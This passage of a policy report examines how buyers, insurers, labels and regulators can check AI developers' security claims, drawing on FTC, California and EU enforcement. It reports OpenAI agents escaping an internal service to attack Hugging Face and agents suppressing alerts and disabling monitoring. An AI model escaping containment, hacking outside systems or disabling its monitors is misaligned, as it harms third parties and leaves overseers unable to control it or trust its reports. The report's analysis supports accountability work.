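The firm should also check how much it could recover from the developer after a leak. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and its competitors offer similar terms, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. At $25 a month for each of its 300 staff, the law firm would pay $90,000 a year. If a leak cost it $3 million, it could recover at most 3% of its loss. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities.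 A buyer still needs to check what these cover, because developers' indemnities generally cover intellectual property claims and not, for example, AI-driven cyberattacks, according to CSIS.

A 300-person firm is unlikely to get all of these terms. Even large companies report accepting liability clauses from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few developers to choose from. European banks have a better negotiating position. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to include audit, inspection and exit rights in contracts for technology that supports critical functions. Several banks can share one audit, which also saves the supplier from answering the same questions repeatedly. A smaller customer could ask for the full audit report, under a confidentiality agreement, instead of inspecting the supplier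 itself.

After signing, the firm should repeat the relevant checks once a year and whenever something important changes, such as the supplier's data centre, its retention rules or the tools a model can use. An incident elsewhere is also a reason to ask questions. After the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI customer could have asked whether the internal service the model escaped through also connected to systems holding customers' files.

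### What governments require of suppliers

US federal agencies generally need a cloud service to pass a programme called FedRAMP before they put government data on it. An independent assessor tests the service against a fixed list of controls, and the supplier keeps reporting vulnerabilities afterwards. Other agencies can reuse the results. But the supplier normally hires the assessor, just as Gujarat's factories hired their own auditors, and the assessment covers only the service that agencies use, which would usually exclude a training cluster.

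Rules written specifically for AI have relied more on promises than on evidence. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write contracts that bar suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without explicit consent. An agency with this clause in its contract still has to check whether the supplier complies.

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, proposes that agencies require AI suppliers to deliver test evidence with their products. The evidence would cover what was tested, how it was tested and how uncertain the result is. Taylor helped set up the US government's AI testing centre and wants it to publish the tests. He now runs a company that develops AI meant to produce trustworthy results, so he might gain from such a rule. He would start with biodefence, child safety and the labelling of AI-generated material, so an agency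 worried about stolen weights or leaked files would have to add its own requirements.

Taylor's precedent is FIPS 140, a US standard for encryption products. NIST has run the scheme since 1995, and he credits it with building the market for trustworthy encryption modules. But such rules can be awkward for software, because each validation applies to a particular version and new versions have often waited more than a year for theirs. An agency may have to choose between a validated product with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. AI services change much faster than encryption modules, so a purchasing rule for AI should specify which changes a supplier may make without a new test.

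### Whether confidential checks help anyone else

Large buyers usually have to keep what they find confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer fixed a problem for everyone or only for the buyer. For example, if a bank's testers discover that a developer's support staff can open any stored chat, the developer might fix the system that everyone uses, which would benefit millions of people. Or it might move the bank's data to a separate system and leave the rest as it was.

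The benefit to the public also depends on what the bank checks. Better protection for shared model weights helps everyone, but the data retention terms a bank negotiates for itself help only that bank. People who hear that leading banks use a chatbot may wrongly assume that the banks have approved the version on their own phones, which may lack those terms.

A contract could let the buyer publish what it tested, when, whether the claim held and whether any serious problem was still open after 90 days. Publishing this wouldn't help an attacker much if the buyer gave only the number of open problems. But the bank has little reason to ask for this clause, because it would pay for information that its competitors could use for free. Government buyers have a better reason, since they spend public money. FedRAMP already publishes a list of the services it has authorised, though the detailed files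 stay restricted.

### What restaurant grades did in Los Angeles

Consumers can't follow the law firm's procedure because they can't negotiate the contract, and one day of an expert's time could cost more than several years of subscription payments. They need someone else to check the developer's security and report the result in a form they can use in a few seconds.

The best-known example is the hygiene grade in a restaurant's window. Inspectors had checked Los Angeles restaurants for years, but customers didn't see the results at the door. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. The county voted for grade cards within a month, and inspectors began issuing them in January 1998.

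*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied the change using every county inspection from 1996 to 1998 and tax records for 13,544 restaurants. It found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

Higher scores might have meant only that inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. They compared admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and with admissions for digestive disorders unrelated to food. They estimated that the grade cards cut hospitalisations for food-related illness by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades.

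Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used the same source of hospital data but covered 26 years instead of five, and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which apparently came mainly from a single large egg ranch, had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades began. Illness then fell across Southern California as the outbreak ended. In neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants, the rate of salmonella illness fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

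Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading rules at the time. The estimated fall in hospitalisations was about 24%, close to the 27% the same method gave for Los Angeles in their version of the data. When they corrected the statistical model, the effect of grading disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They still found a clear fall in illness in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but not compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. That is possible, but illness had started falling before 1998, and the outbreak explains the timing better.

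The health benefit therefore looks doubtful. The findings on inspection scores and revenue are less doubtful, because Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine them and offered no evidence against them. Customers seem to respond to a simple grade even when nobody can show that it makes them safer. This is a concern for security labels, because a developer could earn more from a good grade without reducing the number of leaks. The grades may also be unreliable. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found that New York's inspectors differed so much from one another that the city's grades meant little.

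Where people see the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. A special alert on the pages of the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and those restaurants became less likely to get a second alert. An app store could show a similar warning before someone installs a chatbot.

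### A security label for software that changes every week

Singapore has put security labels on internet-connected devices since 2020. The label has four levels. For the two lower levels, the manufacturer declares that it meets the requirements, such as supplying security updates and not giving every device the same default password. For the third, an approved laboratory also analyses the software, and for the fourth, the laboratory also tries to break into the device. Wi-Fi routers sold in Singapore must meet at least the lowest level, but the label is voluntary for most other products. A label lasts as long as the manufacturer supplies security updates, up to three years.

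Most of the evidence on how such labels affect buyers comes from experiments rather than from sales in Singapore. Shane Johnson and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between hypothetical devices that differed in price, functions and security label. People were more likely to pick a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the label designs, they would pay as much for security as for better functions. People tend to say they would pay more than they actually do, so the effect on real sales is probably smaller.

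An AI service would be much harder to label than a router. If a developer updates its service every week and each update has a 1% chance of breaking a promised protection, the chance of a break within a year is 41% (1 − 0.99^52). A label that expired after three months would cut the chance of a break while it was valid to 12%, but would need four checks a year. It would be cheaper to automate part of the check and withdraw the label as soon as a check fails. Apple's phones already do something like this when they check a Private Cloud Compute server.

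A single letter grade for the whole company would hide too much, since a developer might protect its weights well but its users' chats badly. A consumer label could cover the three promises most consumers care about: deletion, training and staff access. It should name the product, give the date of the last test and link to a page that shows whether the label is still valid. The two lower levels of Singapore's labelling scheme would be a poor model because they rely on the manufacturer's own claims.

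### How insurers could price security

An insurer could reward a developer's good security even if customers never noticed it. If the insurer would have to pay $50 million after a serious leak and puts the chance of one at 4% a year, it expects to pay an average of $2 million a year. An audit that convinced it the chance was only 2% would be worth $1 million a year in lower premiums, which is more than Brundage and colleagues' estimate of what a basic audit costs. Unlike TRUSTe, the insurer would lose money if companies with good audits kept having leaks.

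To set such a price, insurers need to know how often each kind of failure happens, and they have hardly any data. Suppose six frontier developers went five years, or 30 company-years in total, without having their model weights stolen. That would happen 21% of the time even if each company had a 5% chance of theft every year (0.95^30). The same record is also consistent with an annual chance of 0.1%, for which the fair premium would be fifty times lower.

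Insurers also know little about how their clients use AI. In a mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey, which CSIS quotes, insurers said that they collect little data on this and that their answers mostly reflected opinion. The lemons problem applies here too, with the insurer as the uninformed buyer, since the companies with the riskiest systems have the most reason to want cover. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable, and generative AI passed only one without difficulty.

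The size of the possible losses is a separate problem. Insurance normally works because losses are largely independent, as when a fire damages only one warehouse. A flaw in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Better audits would reduce that risk, but the losses still wouldn't be independent. According to Sellers, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. OpenAI may have as much as $300 million in cover for new AI risks, though Semafor notes that sources dispute the figure.

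### Exclusions and new policies

Many insurers responded by preparing to leave AI out of their ordinary policies. In January 2026 three standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers. They remove cover for various combinations of bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", reports that they define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", which would include nearly every chatbot. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's unproven allegation could be enough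 to remove a company's cover.

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to reports that CSIS cites. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own, and in July a lawyer who follows the filings told Insurance Journal that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would adopt them. Customers may also choose insurers that don't exclude AI.

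Someone worried about leaks should look first at separate cyber insurance, which generally still covers privacy and security breaches that involve AI. But if a policy covers the actions of a "user" and defines that as an employee or contractor, it may not pay for damage by an AI agent that nobody directed. In July 2026 the company that writes the standard exclusions confirmed that it was drafting more of them for AI agents.

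Specialist insurers have started to sell the AI cover that other insurers are excluding. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million of cover for problems such as false or inaccurate output. In September 2026 CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy, after a similar step by Beazley (McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). In November Cowbell launched a policy for small companies that use AI agents (Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Beazley's underwriters now ask how a client governs its AI before they offer cover. These questions are useful, but they mostly concern companies that use AI, so they put little direct pressure on the developer that holds the weights.

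### AIUC-1 and the companies that sell it

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines a standard with insurance. It launched in July 2025 with AIUC-1, a security and risk standard for AI agents that Insurance Journal (2025) compares to SOC 2. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", because insurers track what goes wrong and can require clients to take precautions.

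The voice company ElevenLabs bought the first insurance policy based on the AIUC-1 standard. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks on an AI system, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. In August 2026, Lovable became the first coding-agent platform to be certified. Its certificate came with cover from Lloyd's underwriters and was aimed at companies' purchasing departments, as Stan (2026) reported in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*.

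A purchasing department can learn from this that the agent has withstood many known attacks, but not whether the company that trained the underlying model protects its weights or deletes its chats, unless the certificate covers those practices. The number of simulated attacks is also hard to interpret without knowing how varied they were and how many succeeded.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Outside auditors collect evidence and write reports, but AIUC earns more if more companies pass. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis because the companies they rated paid them. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused damage. That risk is a better safeguard than TRUSTe had, but its strength depends on how AIUC and the underwriters at Lloyd's split each loss.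 AIUC also collects premiums immediately, while a serious claim may take years to arrive. Once there is enough data, a buyer should ask how losses from certified agents compare with losses from uncertified ones.

People who write about AI insurance often have a stake in it. In a July 2026 report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that don't mention them and weren't priced for the risk. The figure may be right, but it is also a strong argument for buying AIUC's products.

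### The record of cyber insurance

Supporters of AI insurance often point to cyber insurance. Tomei and colleagues argue that cyber insurers encourage companies to adopt security measures by charging them less if they do, or by refusing to cover careless ones. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD, makes the broader claim that insurers' long questionnaires have raised standards across the whole industry.

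A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, summarised by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required little security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance more attacks. An insurer's questionnaire only records the client's own claims, and an insurer that demanded proof could lose the client to one that didn't.

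The sceptics have the better argument about how insurers behave when they can't check their clients, but AI insurers need not fail in the same way if they get independent audits and a shared record of incidents. CSIS recommends licensing independent verifiers, as California's SB 813 begins to do, and creating a national database of AI incidents. California's confidential incident reports and anonymised annual summaries can't replace that database, because an insurer pricing cover for a particular developer could learn almost nothing from them.

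## Enforcing security promises in law

If a developer won't answer questions, a customer or an insurer can refuse to deal with it, but a government investigator can force it to answer. The investigator then has to compare the company's promises with its conduct, prove that they differ, obtain a remedy and check years later that the company has changed. Throughout, the developer holds most of the relevant facts. By early December 2026, the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the stage of demanding documents and testimony.

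### Grounds to investigate

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A false security promise can be deceptive, and poor protection of people's data can be unfair even if the company promised nothing. The agency can open an investigation without proof, but it needs a reason to look, which usually comes from a customer, a journalist, a security researcher or an employee. A developer that secretly kept its users' deleted chats might never come under suspicion.

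The FTC confirmed its AI investigation on 30 September, the day after the White House accord. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation began before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so the attack can't have been the original reason for it. The agency has declined to say much more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

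Other cases began with what OpenAI and the press had made public. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court in Highlands County to halt OpenAI's model development (News Service of Florida, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). He sought a temporary order barring OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and from letting minors use ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). His request cited the Axios report of tens of thousands of security incidents (Walker, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026). That report was a good reason to investigate, but the number of incidents is a poor measure of how dangerous OpenAI's models are.

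### Compelling documents and testimony

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Having both marketing materials and incident records suits a deception case, because investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew when they approved the wording.

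Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, the agency said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name them. Testimony helps where documents are ambiguous, because an investigator can ask an executive why nobody acted on a warning.

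OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It also expected the government to keep scrutinizing it disproportionately. The FTC had announced no charges against either company by early December.

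A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand, and if it refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. California has moved faster. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

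If that's right, a subpoena revealed within weeks about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had published voluntarily. The two totals may use different definitions, and OpenAI may still have been investigating some of the cases. But both totals come from OpenAI, and investigators who rely on a company's own count can't tell whether the true number is 80 or 200.

The complaint itself gives a reason to doubt the count. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Investigators can't subpoena logs that an agent prevented from being made, but they could check whether OpenAI's list is complete by comparing it with records from its cloud providers and from the organisations its agents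 contacted.

### Comparing the claim with the practice: Zoom

For years, the video-calling company Zoom advertised "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption". With end-to-end encryption, only the participants in a call hold the keys, so the company running the service can't listen in. On 31 March 2020 the Intercept reported that Zoom's meetings didn't work this way. Three days later, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab published evidence that Zoom was using 128-bit keys, which are weaker than the 256-bit ones it advertised.

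The researchers could check the claim because Zoom's app ran on their own computers, where they could study it and watch the data it sent. The FTC announced a settlement with Zoom that November. It alleged that Zoom had misled users since at least 2016 and held keys that could have let the company access the content of meetings.

The FTC also alleged that Zoom had promised to encrypt recorded meetings as soon as they ended, but left some unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days. No user could have discovered this from the app. Most promises by AI developers are more like Zoom's promise about recordings than its promise about live calls, because deletion, staff access and the protection of model weights all happen on the company's machines. Without a leak or a subpoena, an investigator has nothing to compare these promises with.

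Zoom settled without admitting the allegations. It agreed not to misrepresent its security, to run a security programme and to have an outside assessor check that programme every two years for 20 years. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it gave users no money. Zoom later paid $85 million to settle private lawsuits over its privacy and security. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation once a company breaks an order. So if the FTC concludes that OpenAI or Anthropic misled customers, the most likely result is an order like Zoom's, not a large fine.

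### Proving it: SolarWinds

When a case settles, neither side has to prove anything in court. The SEC's case against SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, shows how hard such proof can be. In December 2020 SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. Up to 18,000 customers had installed them, and the US government later attributed the attack to Russian intelligence.

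In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors. The complaint relied heavily on a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described strong password rules and careful limits on who could access what. The SEC compared the statement with internal documents, including a 2018 presentation in which an engineer called the company's remote access "not very secure".

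On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer threw out most of the case. He ruled that general praise of the company's security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts was too vague to mislead a reasonable investor. He also rejected the SEC's argument that weak cybersecurity broke a law on accounting controls, and its claims about how SolarWinds described the attack to investors afterwards. But he let the fraud claims over the Security Statement continue, because it made specific assertions about passwords and access that the internal documents appeared to contradict.

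At that stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so Engelmayer didn't find that SolarWinds had lied. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims and agreed not to bring them again, so nobody will make that finding in this case. The SEC said it was using its discretion, and that the decision didn't necessarily reflect its view of other cases. SolarWinds and Brown paid no penalty.

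The ruling gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer could face a fraud case if it publishes "no single employee can copy our weights" and an engineer's email contradicts that, but probably not if it publishes only "we have robust controls". A cautious lawyer would therefore remove the claims that buyers can check. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring developers to disclose specific facts, such as how many people can open stored chats, or by setting a minimum standard that applies whatever the company has promised.

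### Proof in the cases against OpenAI

None of the suits over the 2026 incidents has reached a decision on the facts, and each would need different evidence. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" enters another's system without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also relies on a Californian law, in force since January, that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

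That law removes one defence but doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Evidence of what OpenAI knew would be in the messages its staff exchanged between late May, when one team noticed an agent reaching the internet, and the attack in July. LASST will probably see those messages only if its suit survives early challenges. One may concern its right to sue, because California's Unfair Competition Law generally requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, while OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

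Bonta's suit alleges deceptive and unfair business practices and doesn't depend on the computer crime law. He also argues that OpenAI's conduct endangers so many people that it is a "public nuisance", a legal category that also covers pollution. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the 31-page complaint, in which he blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth". Such a culture is difficult to prove, but the claim that OpenAI assured the public its experiments ran under constant oversight is much easier to test, because a court can compare the assurance with the staff rota and the alarm records.

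OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the reports and safeguards it has produced since July. Those steps could persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary, but they don't show whether its earlier promises were true.

If a judge granted Florida's request and banned OpenAI from building models without independent guardrails, someone would have to decide whether the guardrails were independent and whether they worked. The court would therefore need an assessor from the first day of the order.

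### Penalties and the good-faith defence

Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so the total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. The combined maximum would be $400,000 if the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled users. Californian courts have sometimes counted very large numbers of violations. Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh because the courts counted more than 200,000 violations at $1,250 each. Bonta also wants restitution and any profits from the alleged violations.

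Press accounts of his suit mention only the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, although SB 53, California's law for frontier developers, has been in effect since January. SB 53 allows larger penalties per violation but covers less. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements applies only to statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its own framework, so it doesn't cover a lie about deleting chats. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* explains that New York and Illinois have adopted the same template, with higher penalties for repeat violations.

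| Law | Maximum penalty | What a developer may not misstate | Defence | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Catastrophic risk and compliance with its framework | The statement was in good faith and reasonable | No known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Largely the same | Largely the same | None; takes effect in January 2027 |
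| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Largely the same | The same | None; takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information it gives the European Commission on request | No intent or negligence | No known fine; power dates from August 2026 |

The good-faith defence protects a developer only if its statement was both sincere and reasonable. Suppose its chief executive, relying on the head of security, sincerely announces that no single employee can copy the model weights. Two months earlier, however, a penetration tester had copied them alone and sent the company a report. The executive's statement was probably unreasonable if she could easily have asked for that report. A state attorney general who never learns of the report can't make that argument, and a company that never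 commissioned a test has no such report to find. Courts could discourage companies from avoiding tests by treating a confident claim about an untested system as unreasonable in itself.

The text that the Illinois Senate passed lets prosecutors avoid the question of good faith. Its good-faith exception covers only false statements, and a developer's failure to follow its own framework is a separate violation. If a framework requires two approvals for every copy of the weights, the state needs to prove only that somebody made a copy with one approval.

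The same text bans every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a customer who relied on a false statement would have to sue under some other law.

Even the higher state penalties could be far below what a large developer saves by neglecting security. But the EU's maximum penalty rises with the developer's revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion, the 3% maximum is $900 million, which is 300 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

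### Supervision after the case: Facebook

In 2012 the FTC finalised an order against Facebook for deceiving users about their privacy. Facebook had to set up a privacy programme and hire an independent professional to assess it every two years for 20 years. It chose the accounting firm PwC.

In 2014 an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, used a personality-quiz app to collect data from Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the app, but Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect data about a user's friends, so he obtained data on up to 87 million people. Kogan passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of the transfer from a Guardian article in December 2015.

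In its next assessment, which covered the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. The heavily redacted public copy doesn't flag the Cambridge Analytica data sharing. Most people heard about it in March 2018, from newspapers and a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, had criticised this kind of supervision two years earlier in *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments* (2016). Journalists often called the reports audits, but he noted that the FTC's orders required only "assessments", a term with a narrower meaning in accounting. In an assessment, the company sets the standard, and the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company's claims about meeting it are fair. An assessor can do this competently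 without asking whether the standard protects anyone, so Facebook could pass while thousands of apps took data about people who had never installed them.

A stricter assessor might still have missed Kogan's app, because a random sample of apps would probably not have included it. But the assessor could have found that Facebook rarely checked what app makers did with the data, which was the bigger problem.

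In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order, and the FTC changed the rules for the assessments. The assessor must now do its own fact-finding, sampling and testing instead of relying mainly on what managers say, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. In 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. The 2017 assessment had found far less to criticise, even though Facebook was breaking the order at the time, but one case can't prove that the new rules made the difference.

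An order must also be specific enough to enforce. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required a "reasonable" security programme but did not specify what the company had to do or stop doing. An FTC or court order requiring OpenAI to "adequately isolate research models" would have the same weakness. The order would be much easier to enforce if it barred research models from contacting any address outside an approved list and required an assessor chosen by the FTC to test this every month without warning.

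### Inspection without waiting for a scandal

All the cases above began after something had gone wrong. The EU's AI Act allows officials to look earlier. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can:

- demand documents and information from the developer;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access through an API or to the source code;
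- require the developer to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market;
- fine a developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or supplies misleading information.

The act also requires developers of the most capable models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with "an adequate level of cybersecurity". A company could therefore break EU law through weak security even if everything it published was accurate. Neither California nor Illinois sets such a minimum. "Adequate" is vague, though the code of practice gives officials a list of measures to ask about.

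The power to evaluate mainly lets officials examine models. It doesn't clearly let them search a developer's offices or try to steal the weights as a test, and most leading developers keep their training clusters outside Europe. National data protection authorities can carry out audits and enter premises, but their job is to protect personal data, not weights. An official who suspects a weakness in a training cluster would have to rely mostly on documents from the developer. A large fine makes lying in those documents riskier only if someone might discover the lie.

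Three major proposals in the US Congress would give federal officials new powers, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. All three would arrange evaluations under a regulator in the Commerce Department, which could block dangerous models, but they would give officials different access:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.
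- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, so officials could refuse until they had the evidence they wanted.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would provide for evaluations but set no binding federal safety standards to judge the results against.

Evaluators embedded in the company would probably learn the most about its security, because they could see a training cluster at work and talk to the people who run it. A check before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, since an unreleased model was mainly responsible. The embedded team could protect stored chats only if its remit included users' data, as is also true of the evaluators in California's AB 1.

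### What stronger inspection would cost

Government agencies would need many more technical staff. In 2019 the FTC told Congress that it had about 40 people working full-time on privacy and data security for the whole economy. If a demand to a single company produced two million documents and a reviewer could read 50 an hour, the review would take 40,000 hours, or about 23 people working for a year. Software can do much of the sorting, but someone with technical knowledge still has to judge which details matter, such as a particular firewall rule. Agencies could hire outside specialists, though many of the best candidates work for developers or hope to.

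Inspectors' files would also be worth stealing. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the hackers took anything, but had to warn the plants that their data might have been stolen. A file listing the weak points of every frontier developer would attract more skilled hackers. Officials could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive records at the developer's offices, as auditors in Illinois may have to.

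The FTC's interest in METR adds to this problem. The agency planned to send demands to outside AI organisations as well as the companies. An evaluator holds confidential material from several developers, who may share less if they expect the government to obtain it. But exempting evaluators entirely would also be a mistake, because an investigator sometimes needs to know what an evaluator saw but did not report.

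An agency that can demand any record can use that power against companies it dislikes. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) argues that the FTC's draft policy on AI accuracy would let officials punish political views in the name of consumer protection. Techdirt's *andrew ferguson* page also reports that a federal court found in May 2026 that an FTC investigation of a transgender health non-profit violated the First Amendment. Techdirt is a fierce critic of the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, so the court ruling is a better reason for concern than Techdirt's opinions. Ferguson also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately, so he both helps make the administration's AI policy and decides whom to investigate.

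None of this shows that the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is political. Both companies had serious incidents, and the FTC reportedly demanded what any competent investigator would want. But outsiders can't see the demands or the evidence, so if the FTC dropped the case, they couldn't tell whether it had found nothing or reached a political deal. The agency could publish a short explanation whenever it closes a major investigation, listing the claims it checked and whether each was true.

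Ferguson himself worries about companies using regulators for their own ends. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for permission to coordinate a slowdown with competitors, Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Ferguson has also accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, according to Walker.

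Ferguson has a point about incentives, since large companies can afford rules that would ruin small ones. But a warning can benefit the company that gives it and still be true, and OpenAI gained nothing obvious from its models' attack on Hugging Face. His argument applies to some kinds of enforcement much more than others. Requiring every developer to get approval before releasing a model would cost a new competitor money before it had sold anything. An investigation into whether a company kept its own promises creates no such barrier, because a small developer can avoid trouble by promising only what it does.
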